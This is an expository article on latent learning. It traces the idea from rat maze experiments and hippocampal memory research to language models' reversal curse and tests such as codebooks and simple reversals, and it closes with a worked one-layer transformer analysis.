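# Latent learning in neural networks: why trained models fail to reuse what they have seen, and whether episodic memory helps

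## Latent learning in animals and the memory systems behind it

Latent learning means learning information that is irrelevant to the current task, in a form that can be used for a different task later. The psychologist Hugh Blodgett introduced the term in 1929 after studying rats at Berkeley. Rats that wandered through a maze without food seemed to learn little, but once food was added, they ran the maze almost as well as rats that had found food there from the start. The idea has recently returned in research on artificial neural networks, where Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that these systems mostly lack the ability and that this explains several of their puzzling failures.

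A language model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer "Who did Plato teach?" but often fails on "Who taught Aristotle?", which researchers call the reversal curse. The same model easily answers the second question if the sentence is in its prompt, so it can draw the inference but often fails to do so from what it learned in training. A rat that passes a water bowl when it is not thirsty, and heads for the bowl later when it is, seems to reuse its earlier experience in a way the model cannot. How far the parallel holds depends on what the rats had learned, which psychologists disputed for decades, and on which parts of the brain they used to learn it.

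### The maze experiments

Many researchers who studied animal learning in the 1920s accepted some version of Edward Thorndike's Law of Effect, the principle that rewards are necessary to strengthen habits. On this view, a rat in a maze forms connections between stimuli, such as the sight and smell of a certain corner, and responses, such as a left turn. Food at the end strengthens the connections that led the rat there, so a rat that never finds food should learn almost nothing.

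Blodgett ran three groups of hungry rats through a six-unit maze, one trial a day, and counted how often each rat entered a blind alley. The first group found food at the end of the maze every day. The second group found none for the first six days, eating only in their home cages about two hours after each run, and then found food at the end of the seventh run. The third group first found food on the third day. According to *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento* (Croake, 1973), a critical review of this literature, the second group entered blind alleys as often on day seven as on day one. Their errors then fell abruptly, almost at once matching those of the first group. Because these rats found the food only after finishing the seventh run, it could not affect their performance until the eighth, and one meal seems too little to have taught them the whole route.

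Blodgett worked in the laboratory of Edward Tolman, who repeated the experiment with C. H. Honzik in 1930, using larger groups and a harder maze of fourteen T-shaped units. One group always found food in the maze, one never did, and one found food only from the eleventh day on. *Tell me why* (2024), a paper on episodic memory, reports that the rats that never found food improved little, while the third group caught up with the rats that always found food after it appeared and then ran even faster. According to Ormrod (2008), Tolman concluded that reward influences performance rather than learning, making an animal more likely to show what it has already learned.

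In both experiments the rats were hungry throughout, so neither shows an animal switching from one goal to another. Spence and Lippitt came closer to showing this. They ran rats through a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. The rats had just eaten and drunk their fill, and they made four runs a day for seven days, two to each side. The only evident reward was a return to a cage with other rats. Then the experimenters made some of the rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the first test run, the hungry rats tended to go left and the thirsty ones right. But Croake reports that when Spence and Lippitt swapped hunger and thirst the next day, the rats failed to switch sides.

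Dozens of such experiments followed. In 1951 the psychologist Donald Thistlethwaite sorted them into four designs, and Croake listed the studies that had succeeded and failed under each. The following tally counts the studies in Croake's lists.

| What the rat does first | What changes before the test | Studies that found latent learning | Studies that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a maze with little or no reward, trial by trial | Food appears | 6 | 2 |
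| Explores an empty maze freely | Food appears | 9 | 2 |
| Runs past food or water when it needs neither | The rat becomes hungry or thirsty | 6 | 2 |
| Runs while hungry or thirsty, past a reward that does not meet its need | The need changes | 6 | 11 |

This tally ignores the size and quality of the studies, and Croake, who had run a successful experiment himself, attributed many of the failures to procedure, such as using dry pellets instead of wet mash or rats that had already run mazes. Even so, the bottom row matters. In that design the animal pursues one thing and must later find another, which is the closest of the four to training a network on one task and testing it on a different one. Rats did poorly, so they too seem to have trouble using information they picked up while strongly motivated to do something else. Thirsty rats that had learned to run to water often kept running to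 the water side when they were hungry. They did better when one experimenter removed the water for a week before the test, so that the old habit faded.

### Maps, habits and hidden rewards

Tolman held that a rat in a maze builds a cognitive map, a record of where things are and what leads to what, and draws on it when a need arises. He objected to the rival mechanism because he could never see how a past pleasure could "act back upon" the right connections merely because they had been used last, as he wrote in an autobiographical sketch reprinted in Ritchie's *Edward Chace Tolman* (1964). He called the latent learning studies the "original crucial experiments" for his view that learning is cognitive. Delmore, however, argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that later psychology has distorted how Tolman's famous paper on cognitive maps is read, and that the paper did not abandon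 behaviorism. Ritchie, who had run experiments with Tolman, similarly noted that Tolman's cognitive terms referred to ways of behaving, not events inside the animal.

The behaviorists replied that the unfed rats had received rewards all along. At the end of each run the experimenter lifted the rat out of the maze, and *Tell me why* itself treats getting out as a small reward. Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale identified another possible reward, escape from a dead end. They let food-deprived rats explore a copy of Blodgett's maze with no food or water in it, and the rats still came to avoid the dead ends.

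Small rewards of this sort can account for Blodgett's sudden drop in errors if incentive multiplies habit. Clark Hull, a leading reinforcement theorist, worked with quantities such as habit strength, drive and incentive, from which, as *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (2024) describes, he hoped to calculate the exact probability of each response on each trial. Much simplified, his later theory reads

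E = H × D × K

where E is the tendency to make a response, H the strength of the habit, D the drive (hunger, say) and K the incentive that the reward provides. Suppose that weak rewards have given the correct turn a habit strength of 0.6 and the wrong turn 0.4. These numbers are invented. If D × K equals 1, the two tendencies differ by 0.2, which the ordinary variability of a rat's behavior might well hide. If food then raises D × K to 10, they differ by 2, and the errors collapse although the rat has learned nothing new about the turns. Meehl and MacCorquodale's own version, which Philip Jensen (1957) quotes in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, has the same structure. A slight existing preference for the true path is multiplied by a food drive that the maze itself now arouses.

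The shape of Blodgett's curve is therefore consistent with both a map and a set of weak habits. Textbooks have tended to miss this. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Robert Jensen (2006) examined 48 introductory psychology texts published between 1948 and 2004. The persistent errors he lists include the claims that the experiments proved reinforcement unnecessary and that behavioral theories could not explain the results.

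Other experiments were harder for the reinforcement account to explain. In 1949 Tolman and Henry Gleitman let rats find food in two different boxes at the ends of a T-maze, nine times in each. They then carried the boxes to another room, fed each rat in one of them and gave it an electric shock in the other. Two hours later, with the boxes back in place, 22 of the 25 rats turned away from the side of the shock. Rats choosing at random would do that well less than once in 10,000 experiments. Both arms had provided food equally often, so the rats had no stronger habit of turning one way that a new incentive could multiply. They apparently combined what they had learned on separate occasions about where each box stood and which one gave a shock. J. P. Seward obtained a similar result that year using only food. Rats that had explored a T-maze mostly chose the arm whose end box they had just eaten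 in, while rats that had not explored it chose at chance. Although Seward leaned toward stimulus-response theory, Philip Jensen notes that he introduced a central mechanism, a "surrogate response", to explain such findings.

Jensen's own experiments suggest the opposite. He built a maze of linked hexagons with movable blocks that could create or remove dead ends. In his first study, rats that had explored the maze for six hours with the dead ends in place later did significantly better at reaching food than rats confined to a small practice maze. In the second, he removed the dead ends during exploration, and the advantage disappeared. There was also no advantage in a third study, where the maze had no dead ends even during the test. A rat with a map of the maze should have benefited from exploring in all three. Jensen's preferred explanation was that rats grow weary of cramped blind alleys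 and avoid them, which then looks like knowledge of the route. But his first two studies had only 21 rats each, so he could easily have missed a modest benefit in the second.

More recent work has also weakened the case for a full map. In a separate experiment in the 1940s, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained 56 rats on a roundabout path to food, then blocked it to see whether the rats would pick a direct route they had never used. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026), a meta-analysis of attempts to repeat that experiment, found poor replicability and little evidence that rats take such shortcuts. Taking a shortcut requires more than latent learning does, so this finding casts doubt on Tolman's explanation of Blodgett's effect but not on the effect itself.

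Animals might also learn something between a map and a habit, such as a successor representation. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) starts from an older finding that the design of the first, unrewarded exposure affects how well rats later learn about a reward. A successor representation records, for each place, how often the animal can expect to visit every other place soon afterwards, given the way it usually moves. This record is useful for goals that come up later, since any place may turn out to hold food, but it also depends on how the animal behaved while forming it.

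### The hippocampus and the lesion evidence

If a rat solves a new problem by going back to an old experience, damage to the system that stores experiences should stop it from doing so. In mammals, the obvious candidate for that system is the hippocampus, a structure deep in the medial temporal lobe. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) reviews evidence that people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides have profound trouble remembering new information, while their language, general knowledge and acquired skills remain intact. Most researchers accept that episodic memory, the memory for the elements of one specific experience, depends on this region.

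The evidence is mixed on whether latent learning depends on the medial temporal lobe. Lampinen and colleagues cite Kimble and Greene (1968) and Myers and colleagues (2003) for the finding that damage there impairs latent learning in some cases, and Kimble and colleagues (1982) and Myers and colleagues (2000) for the possibility that other latent learning processes may not depend on the region at all. The same two research groups thus supplied evidence on both sides, which would make sense if "latent learning" covers several processes. The 2000 study, of patients with amnesia, fits this idea because it reported that representational processes (forming an internal description of what one has met) were disrupted while attentional ones were intact. Some latent learning does not even need the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Wirsig and Grill (1982) found that rats without a neocortex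 learned latently about the taste of salt as well as normal rats did.

Cleaner lesion results would not settle the role of episodic memory either, because a lesion removes everything a region does, and the hippocampus does more than store episodes. John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel argued in their 1978 book, *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*, that it holds a map of the animal's surroundings. A rat without a hippocampus might therefore fail in a maze because it has lost its sense of the layout. The classic experiments also never required a rat to remember any particular run. Blodgett's unrewarded rats went through the same alleys day after day, and a blended record of those runs would have served them as well as a memory of one. Lampinen and colleagues accordingly conclude only that episodic memory may contribute to some forms of latent learning. The animal evidence makes their proposal for neural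 networks plausible, but only experiments on networks can show whether stored episodes help them.

### Two complementary learning systems

Complementary learning systems theory, which James McClelland and colleagues put forward in 1995, explains why a brain would keep a separate store for individual experiences. In the theory, the neocortex learns slowly, through small changes to the connections between neurons. Kumaran and colleagues give two reasons why it must. First, each experience is a single sample from the world, so small steps that average over many samples give a better estimate of how things generally are. Second, the best change to any one connection depends on all the others, so the signals that guide the changes are weak and noisy early in learning. But a slow learner cannot act on a single event, and an animal that has met a lion at a watering hole ought to avoid the place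 from then on. Making one large change to the network to store that event can damage what the network already knows, for instance about less dangerous animals. This damage is called catastrophic interference, and the separate store is there chiefly to prevent it.

That second system is the hippocampus, which stores each experience quickly and keeps it apart from similar ones. Later a fragment, such as the sight of the watering hole, can reactivate the rest of the pattern, including the lion. During sleep and rest the hippocampus replays recent experiences, mixing them together, so that the neocortex can absorb them gradually without losing older knowledge. Some of the evidence for this is causal. When experimenters blocked the output of one part of the hippocampus in mice after a learning session, the mice consolidated the memory poorly. In another study, rats in a water maze at first searched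 as if guided by individual memories, but 28 days later they searched as if guided by a general summary of them.

Protecting old knowledge is different from making new knowledge flexible. The theory originally held that the hippocampus generalizes less well than the cortex, because a store that keeps similar experiences apart also ignores what they have in common. The 2016 revision softened this claim by allowing the hippocampus to activate several related memories together and so discover links between them. Lampinen and colleagues go further, suggesting that what the cortex learns may stay tied to the task or format in which an experience occurred, whereas a recalled episode can be used in ways nobody foresaw at the time. McClelland is an author of the original theory, the 2016 revision and the 2025 paper, so this suggestion is an extension of the theory by one of its founders and needs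 its own evidence.

### The corresponding terms for neural networks

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number attached to it, its weight. Training usually proceeds by gradient descent. The training program compares the network's output with the desired output, expresses the error as a single number L (the loss), and works out how L would change if each weight w changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

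w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Learning by changing a network's weights is called parametric learning, because the weights are the parameters of the function the network computes. A parametric system learns a function from inputs to outputs and, as Kumaran and colleagues define it, does not store each data point. All the training examples change the same set of weights. That makes it the counterpart of the slow neocortex.

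A language model is a network that learns in this way from text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Its loss is the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the text, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the tokens that actually come next. The tokens the model predicts from at a given moment are its context. When a user types a question, the context includes the question and any document pasted above it.

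Models can also use information in their context without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. If the context contains "Plato taught Aristotle", the model can work out who taught Aristotle. But it can't use that sentence in a new conversation that starts with an empty context, because its weights haven't changed.

In AI systems, episodic memory means a store of particular past experiences that the system keeps outside its weights and can recall individually. The experiences may be documents that a language model has read, or trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what an agent observed and did. Unlike a fixed set of weights, the store can grow with every experience. Retrieval selects stored experiences and places them in the context, where the system can use them through in-context learning. The best-known version is retrieval-augmented generation, in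 which a search component finds relevant passages, originally from Wikipedia, and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Such a store resembles the hippocampus only in function, since it returns a saved document word for word, while the brain has to rebuild an episode from a fragment of it.

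## How the gap is defined and measured

A language model that fails to answer "Who taught Aristotle?" may never have learned that Plato taught him, or may be unable to answer questions of that form. Researchers have to rule out both explanations before they can count the error as a failure of latent learning and attribute it to how the model stored the fact.

### The formal sketch

Lampinen and colleagues divide each training experience into three parts. The input x is what the model observes, such as the sentences of a document. The task cue t specifies what to do with the input, for instance through a question about it. The output f(x, t) is the correct response, where f is the rule that assigns a response to every pairing of input and cue. The model learns to predict the whole sequence [x, t, f(x, t)], including the document and the question as well as the answer. If it trained only on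 the answers, it could ignore any sentence that the question did not concern, and it would be unsurprising if it later knew nothing about that sentence.

The same notation covers an agent in a maze, where x is the maze's name and everything the agent has seen and done so far, t is the object it has to reach, and f(x, t) is the best next move.

Different inputs can have the same correct output. The answer to "Who taught Aristotle?" is Plato whether or not a document about Plato is in the context, and the best route from a given spot in a maze does not depend on how the agent got there. In symbols, f(x, t) = f(x′, t) for some other input x′. Latent learning requires this redundancy, because otherwise learning the right answer in one context would not help the model answer in another.

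Suppose the model trains on [x, t, f(x, t)], and another task t′, which it has learned from other examples, could apply to x. If x were in its context, the model would produce f(x, t′) correctly, and it might even predict t′ as a likely question to follow x. Lampinen and colleagues claim that training on the original sequence will still not, in general, enable the model to produce f(x, t′) later, when x is absent. The answer is latent in the training sequence because it follows from x, but the model was never trained to produce it.

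The latent learning gap puts a number on this. For a given task t′, it is

gap = (accuracy on t′ with x in context) − (accuracy on t′ without x, after training on x)

A hypothetical model that correctly answers 95% of reversed questions with the relevant sentence in its context and 5% without it has a gap of 90 percentage points. A second hypothetical model that scores 5% in both conditions has a gap of zero, even though it has learned nothing latently. The gap therefore means little unless accuracy with the sentence in context is high.

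Some researchers use "latent learning" differently. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports that models from the Qwen and LLaMA families improved at mathematics and at operating graphical interfaces during training without rewards. Once rewards were introduced, these models improved more than models that had received rewards throughout. The experiment resembles Blodgett's, in which food was introduced partway through. The definition used here concerns a change of task instead, so a model could benefit from unrewarded training and still fail to say who taught Aristotle.

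### The four conditions

Lampinen and colleagues illustrate their claim with the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" (x) and two questions about it, one forward (t) and one reversed (t′). They ask each question with the sentence in context and with an empty context (x′).

| Condition | What the model sees | Correct answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, with the sentence (x, t) | Plato taught Aristotle. Who did Plato teach? | Aristotle | Succeeds |
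| Forward, without the sentence (x′, t) | Who did Plato teach? | Aristotle | Succeeds |
| Reversed, with the sentence (x, t′) | Plato taught Aristotle. Who taught Aristotle? | Plato | Succeeds |
| Reversed, without the sentence (x′, t′) | Who taught Aristotle? | Plato | Usually fails |

The forward question without the sentence tests whether the fact is in the weights. If the model gets it wrong, it has not learned the fact, which is enough to explain its failure on the reversed question. The reversed question with the sentence tests whether the model understands "Who taught Aristotle?" and can work out the answer. A model that fails here lacks the skill, and better memory would not help. The forward question with the sentence is the easiest of the four, because the model can either read the answer or recall it. Failure there would point to a more basic problem, such as training that had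 not worked.

If a model passes all three tests and still cannot answer the reversed question alone, it has the fact and the skill but does not combine them, which is the failure the definition describes. A model that had not passed those tests could give the same wrong answer for ordinary reasons, such as lacking the fact or the skill.

A model might also fail simply because it has seen a name only at the start of sentences and has had little practice producing it. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) controlled for this in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, when they taught Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model about fictional celebrities. The training texts gave each name before the description, while the test gave the description and required the name. They therefore added training examples in which the model had to output a name from the dataset without any prompt,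 so that it could produce every name.

Plato and Aristotle would also make a poor test for a real language model. Its training text almost certainly includes sentences such as "Aristotle was a pupil of Plato", so it could have learned the reversed fact directly. For a fair test, researchers must control every appearance of the facts in training. Lampinen and colleagues did this by inventing the facts and training new models on nothing else.

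### The codebooks test

In the codebooks test, the model learns thousands of simple substitution codes. There are 4,096 codebooks, each with its own identifier. Every codebook assigns an output symbol to each of the same 40 input symbols, drawing on a pool of 128 possible outputs. Training uses three kinds of document:

- A definition document gives the codebook's identifier and lists all its pairs.
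- An encoding document gives the identifier, a string of input symbols and the same string in code.
- A combined document gives the identifier, then the definition, then an encoding exercise.

Each codebook contributes one definition document, 64 encoding documents and 64 combined ones, for a total of 129 per codebook and 528,384 overall. For some codebooks, the researchers withheld certain pairs from the encoding exercises. The model still sees these pairs wherever the codebook's definition appears, but it never sees them used to encode a string with that codebook.

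A toy version with four input symbols makes the design easier to follow. Suppose codebook K17 turns A into 7, B into 2, C into 9 and D into 4, and the researchers withhold C and D. The model reads the full definition, "A7, B2, C9, D4", many times. It also sees exercises such as A B B A becoming 7 2 2 7. No exercise for K17 contains a C or a D, though exercises for other codebooks do, so the model has practiced encoding both symbols elsewhere. The researchers then run five evaluations, which look like this in the toy version:

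| Evaluation | What the model sees | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the definition | K17, definition | A7, B2, C9, D4 |
| New string of practiced symbols | K17, encode B A A | 2 7 7 |
| Withheld symbols, definition in context | K17, definition A7, B2, C9, D4, encode D C D | 4 9 4 |
| Entirely new codebook, definition in context | K99, definition A5, B8, C1, D3, encode C A D | 1 5 3 |
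| Latent test | K17, encode D C D | 4 9 4 |

This test closely parallels the Plato and Aristotle example. Reciting the definition of K17 shows that the model has stored the pairs C9 and D4, and encoding D C D with the definition in view shows that it can use them. The latent test removes the definition and leaves only the identifier. Encoding a new string of A's and B's is a further check, absent from the Plato example, that the model can use at least part of this codebook from memory. A model that failed this check might just be bad at connecting an identifier with a code.

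The withheld pairs are not rare in training either. Counting the combined documents, 65 of the 129 documents for each codebook include the full definition, so "C9" appears about as often as a typical exercise. C also comes before 9 both in the definition and when the model encodes a string, so if a model can recite the definition but cannot encode with it, reversed order cannot be the cause. The test differs from training in how the model must use the pair and in the format around it.

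### The simple reversals test

The second test again uses reversed facts. Lampinen and colleagues invented 1,000 entities and 20 relations, and gave each relation an inverse. For example, "dax are fiercer than fep" implies "fep are meeker than dax". Every entity has one partner for each relation, which gives 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 forward facts and as many reversals.

The training data include all 20,000 forward facts and 19,800 of their reversals, with the other 200 reversals held out. The researchers also added random tokens before and after each sentence so that the same fact would appear in slightly different contexts. In one eighth of the examples, a forward fact and its reversal appear side by side, which trains the model to derive one from the other in context. The 200 facts with held-out reversals never appear in such pairs.

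The model is then tested on those 200 facts in both directions, with new surrounding tokens for the forward versions. Success on the forward versions shows that it has learned the facts, and a separate check tests whether it can reverse a fact in its context.

This test is generous because the model has seen 99% of the reversals. That is ample data for learning that "fiercer" and "meeker" are opposites and that each forward fact comes with a backward one. The model has also been trained many times to produce the entities' names in both positions. A model that had learned the general rule and could apply it to its stored facts would easily fill in the missing 1%.

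### What models without retrieval can and cannot do

For both tests, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. The networks generally had 12 layers and an estimated 100 million weights, very small by commercial standards. Their weights were random at the start, so they learned only from the invented data.

In the codebooks test, the models recited the definitions well, including the withheld pairs. They encoded new strings of practiced symbols from memory, and encoded withheld symbols correctly when the definition was in context. On the latent test they scored close to zero, no better than chance, which is less than 1% with 128 output symbols.

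The simple reversals showed the same pattern. The models recalled the forward facts and could reverse a fact in context, but their accuracy on the 200 missing reversals was close to zero. The results for each test come from four training runs, and the difference between the latent test and the others is far too large to be explained by one unusual run.

In a separate check, the researchers greatly increased the number of examples the model processed at each training step. The model trained on many more tokens, though many were repeats, and its scores on the latent tests did not improve notably. Placing the relevant document back in the context did raise those scores sharply.

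These results show that the gap can be almost total. A model can reproduce "C9" when prompted and have learned how to encode, yet still be unable to turn C into 9. The results don't show how large the gap is in other models, because these small networks were trained on invented symbols rather than the varied text from which a commercial model learns. Lampinen and colleagues were more careful on this point in the version of the paper published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in June 2026. Its abstract describes the benchmarks as controlled and synthetic, and they revised their claims and limitations in response to reviewers.

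### Measuring the gap in a pretrained model

Researchers cannot choose all the data a commercial model was trained on, but they can teach it new facts by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a small dataset. Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash and found the same kind of failure, which they call a lack of "latent generalization". For comparison, they also tested the model with the entire new dataset in its context.

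Many of their questions had several right answers, which makes scoring harder. Suppose a model has to list the mammals in a dataset of ten, and training stated nine of them in the form "mammals include cats". The tenth appeared only as "dogs are a type of mammal". A model that lists the nine and leaves out dogs has found 90% of the answers and has shown no latent learning whatever. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore calculated a separate score for the answers missing from training:

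held-out recall = (held-out answers the model lists) ÷ (all held-out answers)

In this invented example it is 0 out of 1.

Chaudhry and colleagues also separated reversals by whether the model could reach the answer some other way. If the training text included "Aristotle's teacher was the founder of the Academy" and "the founder of the Academy was Plato", a model could answer "Who taught Aristotle?" by linking the two, without reversing "Plato taught Aristotle". They call a reversal strict when no such route exists. Mixing strict and non-strict cases would make a model look better at reversing facts than it is.

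The size of the measured gap also depends on how the model has to answer, so two studies can report different gaps for similar models because one used an easier test. Earlier work on the same kind of data measured how much probability the model assigned to one correct answer. Chaudhry and colleagues had the model write out all the answers itself, and under this stricter procedure ordinary fine-tuning did poorly, even with extra training data designed to help.

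### What the definition leaves open

Lampinen and colleagues offer their formalization as a sketch and leave its most important condition vague. They expect parametric learning to fail when the new task is "sufficiently different" from what the model learned, but they give no way to measure the difference. This risks circular reasoning, because one could call a task latent whenever a model fails on it and not different enough whenever the model succeeds. The codebooks and reversals tests avoid this problem because the researchers decided which items to withhold before they trained the models. But the researchers could not have predicted from the sketch alone how the models would do on a third test between the two in difficulty.

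Success on unseen questions can also be misleading, because a model may have learned only a regularity in the answers. If every question about a document had the same answer, for example, the model would need to learn only that answer. The same problem arises when two task cues always mean the same thing, or when a task has only a few possible answers. Lampinen and colleagues accept that models readily learn such regularities, and they exclude this kind of success from their claim. Codebooks make a good test because knowing that A becomes 7 doesn't help a model guess what C becomes. Facts about real people and animals are rarely this independent.

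The hardest problem is that ordinary text is not divided into inputs, cues and outputs. When a model learns to predict the last word of "Plato taught Aristotle", "Plato taught" is both the information and the cue, and "Aristotle" is the output. In the next sentence, "Aristotle" may be part of the input. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It also affects their maze experiments, where what the agent sees is hard to separate from what it has been told to do. Nobody can list all the tasks covered by the training of a model that has learned from much of the internet, or say with confidence which of its abilities are latent. Researchers who want to measure the gap in such a model therefore have to teach it something new first.

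## Why training on a fact in one direction leaves the other unlearned

The reversal curse is the most closely studied example of the latent learning gap. A sentence that puts Plato before Aristotle trains a language model to predict Aristotle from Plato, but not the reverse. Researchers disagree about whether this makes failure to recall the fact in reverse inevitable, and whether a model that overcomes it has learned anything more flexible than the reversed statement as a second fact.

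### The original experiment

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named the problem. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". In one set of 30 facts the name always came before the description, and in another the description came first. Each of these facts appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, to help the model learn that such statements are reversible. They then tested the model with new wording.

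| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These figures are for the largest GPT-3 model. Across 12 fine-tuned models of four sizes, the correct name was no more probable than a random one, to within statistical error. Enlarging the dataset, changing the training settings and switching to a Llama model did not help. Yet models could easily reverse such a statement when it was in their context.

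Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. It correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. Still, facts about obscure people probably appear mostly in one order, and Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, note that the problem persists for rare facts even in models trained on trillions of tokens.

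Newer models of the same type still have the problem. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 on facts about parents and children. The model correctly answered 99% of questions asked in the trained direction and 3% of those asked in reverse.

### What next-token training leaves out

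Suppose a model trains on "Alice's husband is Bob". Leaving out the small words, its loss is

L = −log p(Alice) − log p(husband | Alice) − log p(Bob | Alice, husband)

Only the last term of the loss links the two people, and training reduces it by making "Bob" more likely after "Alice" and "husband". To answer "Who is Bob's wife?", the model needs a high p(Alice | Bob, wife), which is not in the loss. The model is also trained to predict "Alice", but only at the start of the sentence, before "Bob" appears.

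A very simple model shows the consequence exactly. Imagine a table Y in which the entry Y(B, A) is a score for how strongly token A suggests that B comes next. The model turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. Jeon and colleagues, building on a 2024 proof by Hanlin Zhu and others, calculated how training on "A B" changes the table. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent makes these changes:

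- Y(B, A) rises by η × (1 − p(B | A)).
- Y(C, A) falls by η × p(C | A), for every other token C.
- Every score that the model uses after B stays the same.

With four possible tokens and all scores at zero, each token has a probability of 25%. If the learning rate η is 1, one training step raises the score for B after A by 0.75 and lowers the other three by 0.25, which lifts the probability of B after A to about 48%. With more training, that probability approaches 100%, but the probability of A after B stays at 25% throughout.

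Berglund and colleagues had similarly suggested that an update on "A is B" may store information about B in the model's representation of A, but that nothing in the update depends on having to predict A from B later.

If this explanation is right, the order of the names should matter more than the meaning of the relation. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small models trained from scratch on invented families. A model trained on "A is the father of B" can be asked "Who is the son of A?", which requires it to know how "father" and "son" are related but still goes from A to B. It can also be asked "Who is the father of B?", which uses the original relation but goes from B to A.

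With suitable training data, the models correctly answered over 95% of the questions that kept the order of the training text. They did far worse when the order changed, even for relations such as friendship that mean the same in both directions. The gap nearly disappeared for facts about jobs, which the training text gave in both orders. Most of these results come from single training runs on text built from templates, but they make it unlikely that the models fail simply because they don't know what "son" means.

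### A one-layer model of two marriages

Unlike a table of independent scores, a real network uses the same weights to process every token, so training on Alice could also change what the model predicts from Bob. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this possibility in a one-layer transformer.

Their model receives a person and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", and gives a score, or logit, to every possible answer. They fixed its attention so that both tokens count equally:

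scores = ½ · W · z(person) + ½ · W · z(relation)

Here z is the vector that represents a token, and W is the product of two weight matrices that the model learns. Each person has a separate coordinate in z, so multiplying W by a person's vector gives one column of W. "Husband" also has its own coordinate, and Ma and colleagues assumed that the vector for "wife" is the negative of the vector for "husband".

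Many different matrices would answer the training questions correctly. With small enough steps, and once the loss is low enough, gradient descent moves towards a matrix that solves this problem:

minimize ‖W‖* such that each correct answer beats every other answer by at least 1

The nuclear norm ‖W‖* is the sum of the singular values of the matrix W. Each singular value measures the strength of one of the independent patterns that make up the matrix, so the sum tends to be small when there are only a few patterns.

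Now suppose that Alice is married to Bob and Carol to Dan, and that the model trains only on the two sentences that name the husbands. Applying the solution from the proof to these couples, and dropping the factor of ½, which only changes the scale, gives this matrix:

| Possible answer | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan | husband |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Carol | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
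| Bob | 0.58 | −0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Dan | −0.42 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

The first four columns form four two-by-two blocks. The lower left block, where wives are the input and husbands are the answer, contains the trained facts. To find Alice's husband, the model adds the "Alice" and "husband" columns. Bob scores 0.58 + 0.17 = 0.75, and everyone else scores −0.25.

The upper right block, where the reversed facts would have to be, is all zeros. To find Bob's wife, the model subtracts the "husband" column from the "Bob" column. Alice and Carol both score 0.17, while Bob and Dan score −0.17. The model therefore ranks the wives above the husbands but can't distinguish Alice from Carol. Ma and colleagues proved that this tie occurs with two or more couples, provided that the minimization problem has a single solution.

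### Breaking the tie with identity sentences

Ma and colleagues then added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". These reveal nothing about who is married to whom. In the model, the relation "name" has a vector of zeros, because going from a wife to her husband and back again leads nowhere new. The extra sentences therefore require only that each person have the highest score in their own column. Solving the same minimization problem with this requirement gives, to two decimal places:

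| Possible answer | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan | husband |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.00 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| Carol | 0 | 1.00 | −0.58 | −0.14 | −1.00 |
| Bob | 0 | −1.00 | 0.86 | −0.14 | 1.00 |
| Dan | −1.00 | 0 | −0.14 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The upper right block is no longer empty. When asked who Bob's wife is, the model now scores Alice at 0.86, Carol at 0.42, Bob at −0.14 and Dan at −1.14, so it answers correctly without having trained on that direction.

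The reason is easiest to see by taking one number from each block, namely how much higher the matching pairs score than the mismatched ones. Let g be this number for the missing, reversed facts. Without the identity sentences, the four numbers form the matrix

[ 0 g ]
[ 1 0 ]

Its singular values add up to 1 + |g|, which is smallest when g is 0. The identity sentences put ones on the diagonal:

[ 1 g ]
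[ 1 1 ]

Now the sum is about 2.24 when g is 0 but only 2 when g is 1. Filling in the reversed facts makes the matrix simpler, because a matrix of identical entries contains one pattern. The other requirements of the problem reduce g to 0.44, which is still enough to break the tie.

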